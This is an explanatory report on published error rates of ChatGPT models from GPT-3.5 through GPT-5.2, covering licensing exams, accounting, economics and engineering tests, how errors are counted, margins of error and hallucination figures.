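# Reported error rates of ChatGPT in healthcare, business, economics and engineering, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

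## How ChatGPT's errors are counted, and which versions were tested

ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025). It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to write a reply one word at a time by choosing words that are likely to come next. This process does not check facts, so a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. At launch, OpenAI (2022) warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

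Researchers have tested ChatGPT on licensing exams, university coursework, patient cases and accounting questions, and the error rates they published run from under 10% to over 90%. To interpret each figure, a reader needs to know which model answered, what the questions were and how the researchers marked the answers.

### One name, several models

The first ChatGPT was free and ran on a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had trained further on sample conversations and human rankings of its answers. OpenAI introduced a paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, in February 2023 and gave its subscribers GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, free accounts received no update that day, so free and paying users were now using different models.

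*GPTEval* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of early tests, uses "ChatGPT" for the older version and "GPT-4" for the newer one, although GPT-4 was by then available inside ChatGPT. Where a paper from 2023 says only "ChatGPT", the reader has to look for the test date and the type of account to work out which version was tested.

OpenAI announced the next version, GPT-4 Turbo, on 6 November 2023 (Crouse, 2023, *OpenAI DevDay*). OpenAI described it as cheaper and more capable than GPT-4, with knowledge of events up to April 2023, whereas GPT-4's knowledge mostly stopped at September 2021. This difference can determine whether a model correctly answers a question about a tax rule or treatment guideline that changed in 2022. GPT-4o followed on 13 May 2024 and was also available to free users, with a lower message limit than subscribers had.

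| Version | Release | Who could use it first | A dated snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 November 2022, as ChatGPT | Everyone, free | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT Plus subscribers; developers from a waiting list | gpt-4-0314 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | Paying developers, as a preview | gpt-4-1106-preview |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Free and paying users | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 |

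From 2024 OpenAI also released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The snapshot names in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models and their shutdown dates, are dated 17 December 2024 for o1, 16 April 2025 for o3 and 7 August 2025 for GPT-5, which became the default for every logged-in user. The GPT-6 family began with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reached the ordinary chat window on 7 October, and its newest members, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, date from 18 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes OpenAI's notices.

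### The chat product and the snapshot

The last column of the table needs explaining. Besides the chat window, OpenAI sells access to its models through a programming interface, where researchers can request a snapshot, the model as it stood on a given date. OpenAI says snapshots let the user "lock in a specific version of the model". For example, gpt-4-0314 is the snapshot from 14 March. The plain name gpt-4 did not guarantee a fixed version, because OpenAI announced from the start that it would automatically move that name to newer versions.

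Users of the chat window can't choose a dated version of the model. They get whichever one OpenAI is running that day, and the company updated it on 15 December, 9 January and 30 January, all in the first two months. OpenAI said the 30 January update would improve factuality and mathematics, which accounting and engineering tests measure. For a while, a label at the bottom of the screen ("ChatGPT Dec 15 Version") let testers record which version they had used.

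The tools around the model changed as well. OpenAI began testing web browsing with subscribers in May 2023, turned it off on 3 July and restored it in late September. Code interpreter, which lets ChatGPT do arithmetic by running a program, reached subscribers in July. Two teams that tested "GPT-4 in ChatGPT" that year may therefore have tested different combinations of model and tool. Settings can also change while the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, in one mode by accident, and restored that mode on 4 February. Programmers can now call the chat product's current model under the name chat-latest, but according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the model behind that name changes regularly, so it is unsuitable for repeating an old test.

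OpenAI also retires model snapshots. It shut down gpt-4-0314 on 26 March 2026 and set 23 October 2026 as the end date for gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4. By November, its list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included those two. A reader who doubts a figure from 2023 therefore cannot put the same questions to the same model again through OpenAI's ordinary service.

### What counts as a wrong answer

An error rate is the share of questions or cases that ChatGPT answered wrongly. Most studies publish accuracy, the share answered correctly, and the error rate is 100% minus that figure. What counts as a wrong answer varies a good deal between studies.

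*The Human Factor in Detecting Errors of Large Language Models* (2024) defines an error as a response that contains false information or leaves out true information that the question called for. One of its examples is a request for the names of all seven layers of the OSI model, a standard description of computer networks. A response that lists only three is an error, even though it contains nothing false.

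Multiple-choice marking does not detect that second kind of error. The marker only compares the chosen letter with an answer key, which makes the result quick to get and easy to check. Blind guessing produces an error rate of 75% on questions with four options and 50% on true-or-false questions, so an error rate of 45% is much better than guessing on the first sort of test but only slightly better on the second. Researchers must also decide what to do when ChatGPT declines to answer. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly, and the December 2022 update made refusals rarer. Studies that count refusals as errors will report different rates from studies that drop those questions, even if the transcripts are identical.

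The number of attempts also affects the error rate, because ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time. The simplest method is to ask each question once. In its June 2025 notes on o3-pro, OpenAI used a stricter rule, counting a question as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its error rate is 20% under the first rule but 59% under the second, because it gets all four attempts right only 41% of the time.

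When examiners give partial credit, the "error rate" is the share of points lost. Mao and colleagues describe a computer science exam with ten exercises worth 40 points in total. ChatGPT earned 20.5 points and GPT-4 earned 24, so they lost about 49% and 40% of the points. The share of exercises containing a mistake could be much higher, since a small mistake in every exercise would lose few points.

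For free text, such as advice to a patient, experts usually read each answer and rate it. The error rate then depends on whether partly correct answers count as errors. If raters find 60 of 100 answers fully correct, 25 partly correct and 15 wrong, the error rate is 40% when partly correct answers count as errors and 15% when they don't. Tests of diagnosis involve a similar choice. In one that Mao and colleagues cite, the researchers wrote 30 clinical vignettes (short patient cases), asked for ten possible diagnoses for each, and checked whether the right one appeared anywhere in the list. Checking only the first diagnosis would be a stricter test of the same answers.

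Some studies report only a grade or a pass, so the reader has to infer the error rate. If the pass mark is 50%, a pass shows that ChatGPT lost at most half the points. If a B covers 80% to 89%, a B suggests that it lost 11% to 20%, though for an essay that figure reflects a judgement of quality, not a count of wrong answers. Course grades also depend on how the coursework and exams are weighted. In a first-year physics course, also covered in Mao and colleagues' survey, ChatGPT scored above 90% on in-class quiz questions and programming but did poorly on homework and exams, and its weighted total was 53%. Giving programming more weight would have raised that total.

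### Why a percentile is not an error rate

A percentile is the share of human test-takers who scored lower, not the share of questions answered correctly. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it placed the model's score on a simulated bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers, around the top 10% of test-takers. That ranking doesn't give the model's error rate. On a hard exam where the typical candidate gets 55% right, a model that also gets 55% is near the 50th percentile with an error rate of 45%. On an easy exam, a model could get 90% right and still rank below most test-takers. The percentile also depends on who sat the exam, since the same answers rank higher among people retaking it after a failure than among first-time candidates. Converting a percentile into an error rate requires the full table of human scores.

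### Three true descriptions of one improvement

In an invented exam of 100 questions, the older version gets 60 right and the newer version gets 80. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%, which is an increase of 20 percentage points, or of one third relative to the older score. Errors have fallen from 40 to 20, a relative error reduction of one half. All three figures are correct, and a paper can report any of them. "Accuracy up a third" in one abstract and "errors halved" in another may therefore describe the same exam, though a reader could easily take them for different results.

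The descriptions also rank improvements differently, as two more invented exams make plain:

| Accuracy, older to newer | Gain in points | Relative rise in accuracy | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 10 | 33% | 14% |
| 60% to 80% | 20 | 33% | 50% |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 6% | 50% |

The safest way to check a reported change in error rate is to find both original percentages and recalculate it. Even then, the change is due to the newer model only if nothing else changed. The version gain is the part of the difference that comes from the model alone, with the same prompts and tools. Head-to-head studies give the clearest evidence of it because they give both versions the same questions and mark the answers in the same way. Comparing one team's GPT-3.5 figure with another team's GPT-4 figure mixes the version gain with the effects of any differences in questions and marking.

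### How far chance can move a figure

Exams are samples. A different set of 60 questions from the same subject would have given a somewhat different score, and the margin of error estimates how different. For an accuracy p on n questions, the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the typical size of the chance variation, and multiplying it by 1.96 makes the range wide enough to contain the true value in about 95 samples out of 100. At 70% accuracy on 60 questions, the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 60 is 0.059, so the margin is about 12 percentage points and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 82%. With 1,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. The margin for the error rate is the same, because swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the result.

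The formula is unreliable for very small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, it gives a margin of zero for ten correct diagnoses out of ten, even though a model with a true error rate of 26% would get all ten right about one time in twenty.

The difference in accuracy between two versions has its own margin of error. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on two separate sets of 60 questions, the 20-point gain has a margin of about 16 points. The margin can be smaller when a study tests both versions on the same questions, because the difficulty is then the same for both. If the newer version corrected 14 of the older one's mistakes on the same 60 questions and made 2 new ones, the gain is again 20 points, but the margin is about 12.

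These margins account only for chance in which questions were asked. They don't include the effects of the marker's choices, the wording of the prompt or the date of the test. OpenAI noted at launch that ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly after the question was slightly reworded. Mao and colleagues also found that different prompts can produce very different results.

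### Pooling many studies

A meta-analysis pools separate studies into one average, usually giving more weight to those with smaller margins of error. Pooling works well when the studies measure roughly the same thing. Heterogeneity is variation between their results beyond what chance would produce. Suppose one study finds 50% accuracy on 60 questions and another finds 80% on 1,000. The 30-point gap is much larger than their margins of error, about 13 and 2.5 points. Combining all the questions gives 78%, which is close to the larger study's result but far from the smaller one's. Analysts often report heterogeneity as I², the percentage of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. When I² is high, the spread of the individual results is more informative than the average, because accuracy on the next exam may be close to either study's result.

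## First tests of GPT-3.5, November 2022 to March 2023

Every test from ChatGPT's first fifteen weeks measured GPT-3.5. Several papers call the model "GPT-3" or "Chat GPT3", but GPT-3 is an older and much weaker system.

### Medical licensing questions

American doctors have to pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three steps. Step 1 tests basic science, Step 2 CK tests clinical knowledge, and doctors usually take Step 3 after at least six months of practice. The pass mark varies by year but is about 60% correct.

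In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) used 350 of the 376 official sample questions released in June 2022, leaving out those with images or graphs. They asked each question in three ways: as an open-ended question, as the original multiple-choice item, and as multiple choice with an instruction to explain the options. Each attempt began in a new chat. Two doctors independently marked the replies as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third doctor settled the 21 items on which they disagreed.

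Indeterminate replies greatly affect the error rates, so each cell in the table below gives one rate that excludes them, followed by one that counts them as errors.

| How the question was put | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 25.0% / 54.6% | 38.5% / 45.9% | 31.2% / 38.5% |
| Multiple choice | 44.2% / 63.9% | 40.9% / 43.1% | 38.7% / 44.3% |
| Multiple choice with explanation | 35.5% / 58.8% | 47.6% / 50.5% | 34.8% / 40.2% |

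The top left cell shows how much the two methods can differ. Its percentages imply that, of 119 Step 1 questions, ChatGPT got 54 right and 18 wrong, and gave 47 replies that the doctors could not classify. Kung and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT performed at or near the passing threshold. Six of the nine scores reach 60% if indeterminate replies are left out, but only one does if they count as errors. Counting them as errors allows a better comparison with human candidates, who get no credit for an undecided answer.

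Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT. On official sample questions, it answered 31 of 87 wrong for Step 1 (35.6%) and 43 of 102 wrong for Step 2 (42.2%). The margin of error on each score is about 10 points, so neither score is clearly above or below the pass mark.

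The same team also used 100 questions per step from AMBOSS, a revision question bank for medical students. ChatGPT got 56% and 58% wrong. Changing the source of the questions raised the error rate by 16 to 20 points, with the same model and markers. Difficulty probably explains some of the increase. AMBOSS rates its questions from 1 to 5, and on the Step 1 set ChatGPT missed 5 of the 14 easiest and all 9 of the hardest.

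Gilson and colleagues also ran the older GPT-3 on the same four sets. It got between 75% and 83% wrong, which is close to guessing. Other papers from these months use the label "GPT-3" for GPT-3.5, so their error rates are for a different model.

They also sorted ChatGPT's 74 mistakes on the official questions by cause. In 29 cases, ChatGPT had the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. For example, it noted that a young woman had trouble taking pills regularly but still recommended the contraceptive pill over an intrauterine device. Another 20 mistakes came from missing or false information, and 22 came from both causes. Only 3 involved arithmetic or statistics.

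The two studies disagree most on Step 1. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, Gilson and colleagues found that 35.6% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, while Kung and colleagues found 44.2% or 63.9%, depending on how indeterminate replies are counted. Gilson and colleagues dropped questions whose answers came as a table and had no separate category for undecided replies. These choices may explain some of the gap, but neither paper gives enough information to work out how much. *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide*, a later review, covers studies of this kind up to March 2024.

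### Thirty-six patient cases

Licensing questions give all the information about a patient at once, whereas doctors learn it in stages. Rao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, tried to reproduce these stages by giving the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT 36 clinical vignettes from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. In a single chat for each case, they asked which conditions the doctor should consider, which tests to order, what the final diagnosis was and how to treat the patient. Three people ran each case separately, and the team averaged the scores.

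ChatGPT scored 71.7% overall, an error rate of 28.3%. Its error rate was 39.7% on the first list of possible diagnoses and 23.1% on the final diagnosis.

All three figures come from the same model in the same conversations. ChatGPT had only the patient's history, symptoms and physical examination when it made its first list of possible diagnoses. By the final diagnosis it also had test results, and Rao and colleagues attribute the improvement of nearly 17 points to that extra information. The paper came out in August 2023, five months after GPT-4, but none of its figures are for GPT-4.

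Many of the questions asked ChatGPT to select every item that applied from a list, and it earned a point for each correct decision. Random guessing would earn about half the points where each decision is a yes or a no, so 60.3% on the first list is a modest result.

Some test questions or their answers may also have been in the model's training data, a problem called question leakage. Of the 36 cases, 34 were online by September 2021, when ChatGPT's training data ended. Kung and colleagues had guarded against leakage by choosing questions from 2022 and searching for a sample of them on Google.

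ChatGPT's errors included recommending unnecessary tests and, in several cases, refusing to give a diagnosis. On the few questions that required a number, it tended to name the right drug but give the wrong dose.

### An MBA exam and 28,085 accounting questions

ChatGPT had more trouble with numbers in business subjects. In January 2023 Christian Terwiesch, a professor of operations management at the Wharton School, gave it five questions from the final exam of his MBA course. In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?* (Terwiesch, 2023), he graded its answers B to B-, which would have been enough to pass the exam that let students skip the course, "though by a very small margin".

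Three answers earned an A+. One correctly identified the slowest step in an iron ore plant, which required two capacity calculations. On a similar question about a cranberry plant, ChatGPT named the right bottleneck but miscalculated its capacity. It multiplied 5 docks by 8 minutes by 75 barrels and got 300 barrels an hour. The method was wrong, and so was the multiplication, which should have given 3,000. The correct capacity was 2,812.5 barrels an hour. Terwiesch gave ChatGPT's answer a C at best, and a B- after he supplied a hint.

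ChatGPT did worse on a question about queues at a voting machine, answering that voters would wait 50 minutes when the correct wait was 25. Given a hint, it answered 30 minutes on its second attempt, and Terwiesch awarded a B. When he asked the original question again the next day, without the hint, ChatGPT answered correctly. He wrote that either it had learned from the feedback or he "just got lucky".

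These grades can't be turned into a single error rate. In the last question, on a Japanese method of controlling stock, ChatGPT agreed with a statement that Terwiesch had intended to be false. He accepted its explanation and gave an A+, but strict marking by his answer key would have counted an error. On ChatGPT's first attempts, the error rate is 20% if the marker looks only at final answers and accepts that explanation, 40% if the marker follows the key, and 60% if the working has to be right too.

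Fortune (2023) covered the paper in the week it appeared, and Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, answered the question in the paper's title with a solid "yes". The evidence for that answer was thin, since the test had only five questions from one course, and the one professor who marked the answers knew that a machine had written them.

In *The ChatGPT Artificial Intelligence Chatbot* (Wood, Achhpilia and colleagues, 2023), 328 authors at 186 institutions in 14 countries tested ChatGPT on accounting questions. In December 2022 and January 2023 they entered 25,817 questions from 869 of their own exams and quizzes, plus 2,268 from textbook question banks. Each lecturer marked ChatGPT's answers and supplied the students' average score.

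Students scored 76.7% on average, losing 23.3% of the points. ChatGPT scored 47.4% (52.6% lost) when only fully correct answers earned points, and 56.5% (43.5% lost) when partly correct answers earned half. The lecturers gave it zero on 636 questions that it couldn't attempt, such as those with images. ChatGPT beat the student average on 11.3% of assessments, or 15.8% with partial credit. Radboud University's *ChatGPT put to the test*, an interview with two of the co-authors, gives the first figure as 11% of questions instead of assessments.

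The figure 56.5% appears a second time in the paper with another meaning. Ignoring how many points each question was worth, ChatGPT answered 56.5% of the gradable exam questions fully correctly and another 9.4% partly correctly. The breakdown by type of question is more useful than either average:

| Type of question | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false and similar | 68.7% | 4.5% | 26.8% |
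| Multiple choice | 59.5% | 4.2% | 36.3% |
| Short answer | 39.1% | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| Worked problem | 28.7% | 40.6% | 30.7% |

Worked problems, which require step-by-step calculation, have by far the highest error rate if anything short of full marks counts as an error, at 71.3% compared with 40.5% for multiple choice. If partly correct answers count as correct, worked problems have a slightly lower error rate than multiple choice.

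On the textbook questions, ChatGPT answered 83.1% of auditing questions correctly but only 55.5% of managerial accounting questions. Wood and colleagues suspected that it did better on auditing because those questions contain less mathematics, but they did not test this. They did record errors such as adding two numbers in a subtraction problem.

The team collected data over two months, so they could also check whether OpenAI's updates had changed the results. They split the questions into ten groups by date. ChatGPT got 57.3% right in the earliest group and 55.9% in the latest, so they concluded that it had not meaningfully improved. All of these were class exams and textbook questions. Researchers turned to professional certification exams later in 2023.

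### College economics

The Test of Understanding in College Economics (TUCE) is a standard American test for introductory courses. Its microeconomics and macroeconomics versions each have 30 four-option multiple-choice questions. For *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics* (2023), Geerling, Mateer and colleagues entered the questions one at a time on 8 February 2023. They counted a reply as wrong if it gave several answers or an answer that wasn't among the options, and ChatGPT gave replies of both kinds. One microeconomics question depended on an image that ChatGPT couldn't see.

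ChatGPT answered 19 of 30 microeconomics questions and 26 of 30 macroeconomics questions correctly, so its error rates were 36.7% and 13.3%. With so few questions, the margins of error are about 17 and 12 percentage points.

ChatGPT's microeconomics score ranked at the 91st percentile among students who had just finished a course, even though it got more than a third of the questions wrong. The test is hard for students, who after a full semester get an average of 12.77 questions right, or about 57% wrong. An average near 50% helps the test separate strong students from weak ones. The macroeconomics score ranked at the 99th percentile, against a student average of 14.19 questions right.

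By contrast, ChatGPT got 56% of the AMBOSS Step 1 medical questions wrong and ranked at the 30th percentile of the question bank's users. Those users are medical students preparing for a licensing exam, who know their material much better than first-year economics students know theirs.

Geerling and colleagues titled their February draft *ChatGPT has Mastered the Principles of Economics* and changed "Mastered" to "Aced" for the journal. An economics blogger, in *ChatGPT passed the Test of Understanding of College Economics* (2023), thought even "aced" was too strong given ChatGPT's mistakes in microeconomics. In January, the economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on a different kind of exam, his own midterm.

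### Ten engineering subjects

*ChatGPT versus engineering education assessment* (Nikolic, Daniel and colleagues, 2023), the broadest early study in engineering, tested the free version of ChatGPT in early 2023 on the assessments for ten subjects at seven Australian universities. ChatGPT passed three subjects and failed five, and two were too close to call.

The team could give percentage scores for four subjects. ChatGPT earned 68.2% in introductory programming, 58% in mathematics, 56.9% in physics and 47% in manufacturing technology, so it lost between 32% and 53% of the marks. The lecturers graded most written work only as pass or fail, because they knew ChatGPT had written the answers and didn't trust themselves to grade them fairly.

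These marks are close to the best case, and a student who pasted in the original questions once would probably have done worse. When an answer failed, the lecturer reworded the question and tried again until ChatGPT passed or a pass looked impossible. The lecturer also had to describe diagrams in words, which takes some understanding of the problem. The team assumed that students could use ChatGPT in every exam, although some were held in person.

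The pattern of errors is clearest in mathematics. The lecturers asked for the eigenvalues of a small matrix (certain numbers that characterise it). The matrix had only zeros below its diagonal, so its eigenvalues were the diagonal entries, 1, 2 and 3. ChatGPT explained the general method correctly but made an algebra mistake and found only one eigenvalue. On later attempts it found two, and then three. The eigenvectors it gave were wrong every time.

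ChatGPT handled simple coding exercises well but could not complete a larger project that involved reading and analysing a data file. In subjects based on research and writing, it invented references, including one with a plausible title and a fake identifier. In online quizzes, it did well on general facts, but in one subject it got only about half right when the questions depended on what the lecturer had taught.

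### What observers made of the results

By March 2023 the common view was that ChatGPT scored near the pass mark, calculated badly and was better at recalling facts. It did score near the pass mark in medicine and engineering, though the medical scores depend on how the indeterminate replies are counted. The pass-mark claim fits accounting less well, since ChatGPT lost about twice as many points as the students did.

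Several teams independently found similar calculation errors in accounting, mathematics and operations management, so the evidence for those subjects is strong. There is little such evidence for medicine, because the licensing questions required hardly any arithmetic. Wood and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT did well on questions that covered long-standing rules and needed little judgement. Rao and colleagues found it about 16 points worse at listing possible diagnoses than at answering general medical questions. But ChatGPT's facts were unreliable too, with missing or false information playing a part in 42 of the 74 mistakes that Gilson and colleagues classified.

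Most of the researchers expected the next model to do better. Wood and colleagues thought that accuracy might improve "perhaps drastically". GPT-4 came out days before Nikolic and colleagues submitted their paper, so they tested it on the physics exam and found an overall improvement of only 2%. GPT-4 did slightly better than the older model on some questions and worse on others. Based on this one exam, they expected no major differences on similar assessments, at least until GPT-4 could use Wolfram Alpha, a program built for mathematics, for its calculations.

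## OpenAI's own error figures, from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023

Lecturers and doctors outside OpenAI produced the early figures for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published its own comparison alongside GPT-4 in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains scores on exams written for people and the results of an internal test for false statements.

### Thirty-four exam results

The exam table compares the two versions on 34 tests, including the American bar exam, AP exams (which American pupils sit for university credit), sommelier exams and programming exercises. GPT-4 scored higher on 26, the same on seven and lower on one, a school mathematics contest where it earned 30 points out of 150 and GPT-3.5 earned 36. The two tied on that contest when OpenAI left out the images. Three of the seven ties were on tests of writing or English, and on AP English Literature both versions ranked between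 the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

Most of the results are grades or scaled scores. Eight convert directly into error rates:

| Test | GPT-3.5 error rate | GPT-4 error rate | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 47% | 25% | 47% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| Sommelier theory, introductory | 20% | 8% | 60% |
| Sommelier theory, certified | 42% | 14% | 67% |
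| Sommelier theory, advanced | 54% | 23% | 57% |
| LeetCode programming, easy | 71% | 24% | 66% |
| LeetCode programming, medium | 90% | 74% | 18% |
| LeetCode programming, hard | 100% | 93% | 7% |

GPT-4 made fewer errors on all eight, but it still failed most of the harder programming exercises. The table has no accounting or engineering exam, and for economics it has only AP grades, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 got a 4 in microeconomics and a 2 in macroeconomics, and GPT-4 got a 5 in both. The 2 is surprising because a month earlier Geerling and colleagues had found ChatGPT much stronger in macroeconomics than in microeconomics. The difference may be partly because the AP exam includes written answers and their test did not.

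OpenAI took the exams from public materials and used different prompts for multiple-choice and written questions. It chose the prompts using one group of exams and reported results on others. It did not train the models specifically for the exams. When removing questions that the model had seen in training changed a score, OpenAI reported the lower one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took the same exams, so the table compares them directly. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training method.

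The report's second table, on standard research benchmarks, is less useful for measuring the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. For that table, OpenAI tested GPT-4 before its final training on human feedback, which is not the model that ChatGPT subscribers used. On MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the error rate fell from 30.0% to 13.6%. On GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 42.9% to 8.0%. The new model alone can't account for all of the GSM-8K fall, because OpenAI had included some GSM-8K practice problems in GPT-4's training data and lists a step-by-step reasoning prompt only for GPT-4.

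### The bar exam and the 90th percentile

The best-known result in the exam table is for the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use. GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, which OpenAI placed around the 10th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th. Half of the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical writing tasks. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had tested GPT-3.5 on only the multiple-choice half, where it scored above the 25% expected from guessing but below the 58% to 62% that usually goes with a pass. Daniel Katz and colleagues ran the full simulated exam for GPT-4.

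The exam's developer does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the one it reported. *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traced the likely origin to a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, so GPT-4 ranks higher against them. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

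Martínez then estimated GPT-4's rank among people taking the exam for the first time, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Martínez took the average, 287.6, from official data and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. On these assumptions, about 62% of first-time candidates would score below GPT-4's 298, and about 31% would score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 therefore outscores 31 of the 69 candidates in every hundred who pass, which puts it at the 45th percentile of that group. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th, which matches a score of 300 in the paper's tables.

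| GPT-4 ranked against | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

On the multiple-choice half, Katz and colleagues had found an error rate of 24.3%, and Martínez got 24.4% from 50 new runs. The prompt made a larger difference. GPT-4 got 29.1% wrong when it was simply asked to answer the question, and 20.5% wrong when the prompt included sample questions and answers.

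Martínez had less confidence in the essay marks. Official markers are trained, follow a detailed guide to each question, and practise on a shared set of 30 essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues reported no such guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by Maryland's examiners, but the marks those answers received are unknown. Some of the team, who were lawyers but not trained bar examiners, marked the essays, at first knowing which ones came from the model. They also gave blinded samples to independent lawyers to mark.

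The original researchers rejected Martínez's lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Both sides agree that GPT-4 improved greatly. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so even by his ranking GPT-4 rose about 60 percentile points. But the February comparison group is hard to defend as a basis for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and the 90th percentile is too high for any of the other groups. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, objects that passing the exam once is limited evidence about real legal problems, and that nobody had replicated the experiment. After Martínez's reruns, the second objection holds only for the written half.

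### The first test of false statements

OpenAI's other measure in March 2023 was a set of nine internal tests of factual accuracy, with questions designed to make models give wrong answers. OpenAI counted an answer as correct if it agreed with an ideal human response. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest of three GPT-3.5 versions of ChatGPT.

OpenAI showed the scores behind that gap only as bars on a chart. A fall of 19 points would have removed about a third of the errors if the old error rate was 60%, and nearly two thirds if it was 30%. The questions were also deliberately hard, so neither model's score measures how often it misled ordinary users.

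On TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, GPT-4 scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before it was trained on human feedback and much better afterwards. Before this training, GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched the answer's chance of being right, but afterwards the match was much worse.

### When newer models invented more

The AI industry calls an invented or false statement a hallucination. OpenAI reports hallucination rates in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. These rates have not fallen steadily.

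On PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, o4-mini hallucinated in 48% of its responses, three times the rate of the older o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. The larger o3 also did worse than earlier models. Candid.Technology pointed out that o4-mini is smaller and cheaper than o3, so nobody expected it to do better, but that doesn't explain why o3 got worse.

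The next small reasoning model was gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists as the successor to o4-mini. OpenAI compared the two on SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two follow from them:

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
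| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Error rate if declining counts as an error | 76% | 78% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions attempted | 76% | 54% |

The newer model's error rate is two points higher when calculated the usual way, as 100% minus accuracy. Counting only false answers, it made about a third as many errors as the older model. A user who acts on whatever ChatGPT replies is much better off with the newer model, although more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.

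OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) used this comparison. It argued that most leaderboards reward guessing because they rank models by accuracy alone. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, and wrong answers and refusals both score zero, a guess averages 0.2 marks and a refusal gets none, so guessing is always better. If a wrong answer instead loses a mark, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 marks, and the model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below one half. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, OpenAI called the existing practice an "epidemic".

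The arithmetic is correct, and it applies to most of the exams that researchers gave ChatGPT. It doesn't explain why o3 and o4-mini made up more information than o1, because the same incentive applied to all three.

### With and without web search

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and the reasoning models. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) gives the share of incorrect claims as 9.6% for GPT-5 and 12.9% for GPT-4o, a relative reduction of 26%. It also reports that GPT-5 gave 44% fewer responses with at least one major factual error. These figures probably do not describe GPT-5 Thinking, because GPT-5 is a family of models and the system card names gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor.

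For the Thinking versions, two secondary accounts give different sets of figures. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), citing Mashable, gives hallucination rates without web browsing and notes that the rate for GPT-5.2 drops when browsing is on. Aigazine gives lower rates, which are probably the ones with browsing:

| Model | Hallucination rate without browsing | Responses with a major error, probably with browsing | Incorrect claims, probably with browsing |
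|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Without browsing, each version improved on the last. In the other two columns, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5. Aigazine put GPT-5.2's improvement at roughly 30 to 40 percent, which is about right for major errors if the baseline is GPT-5.1. Compared with GPT-5, the rate fell only 21%, from 7.3% to 5.8%.

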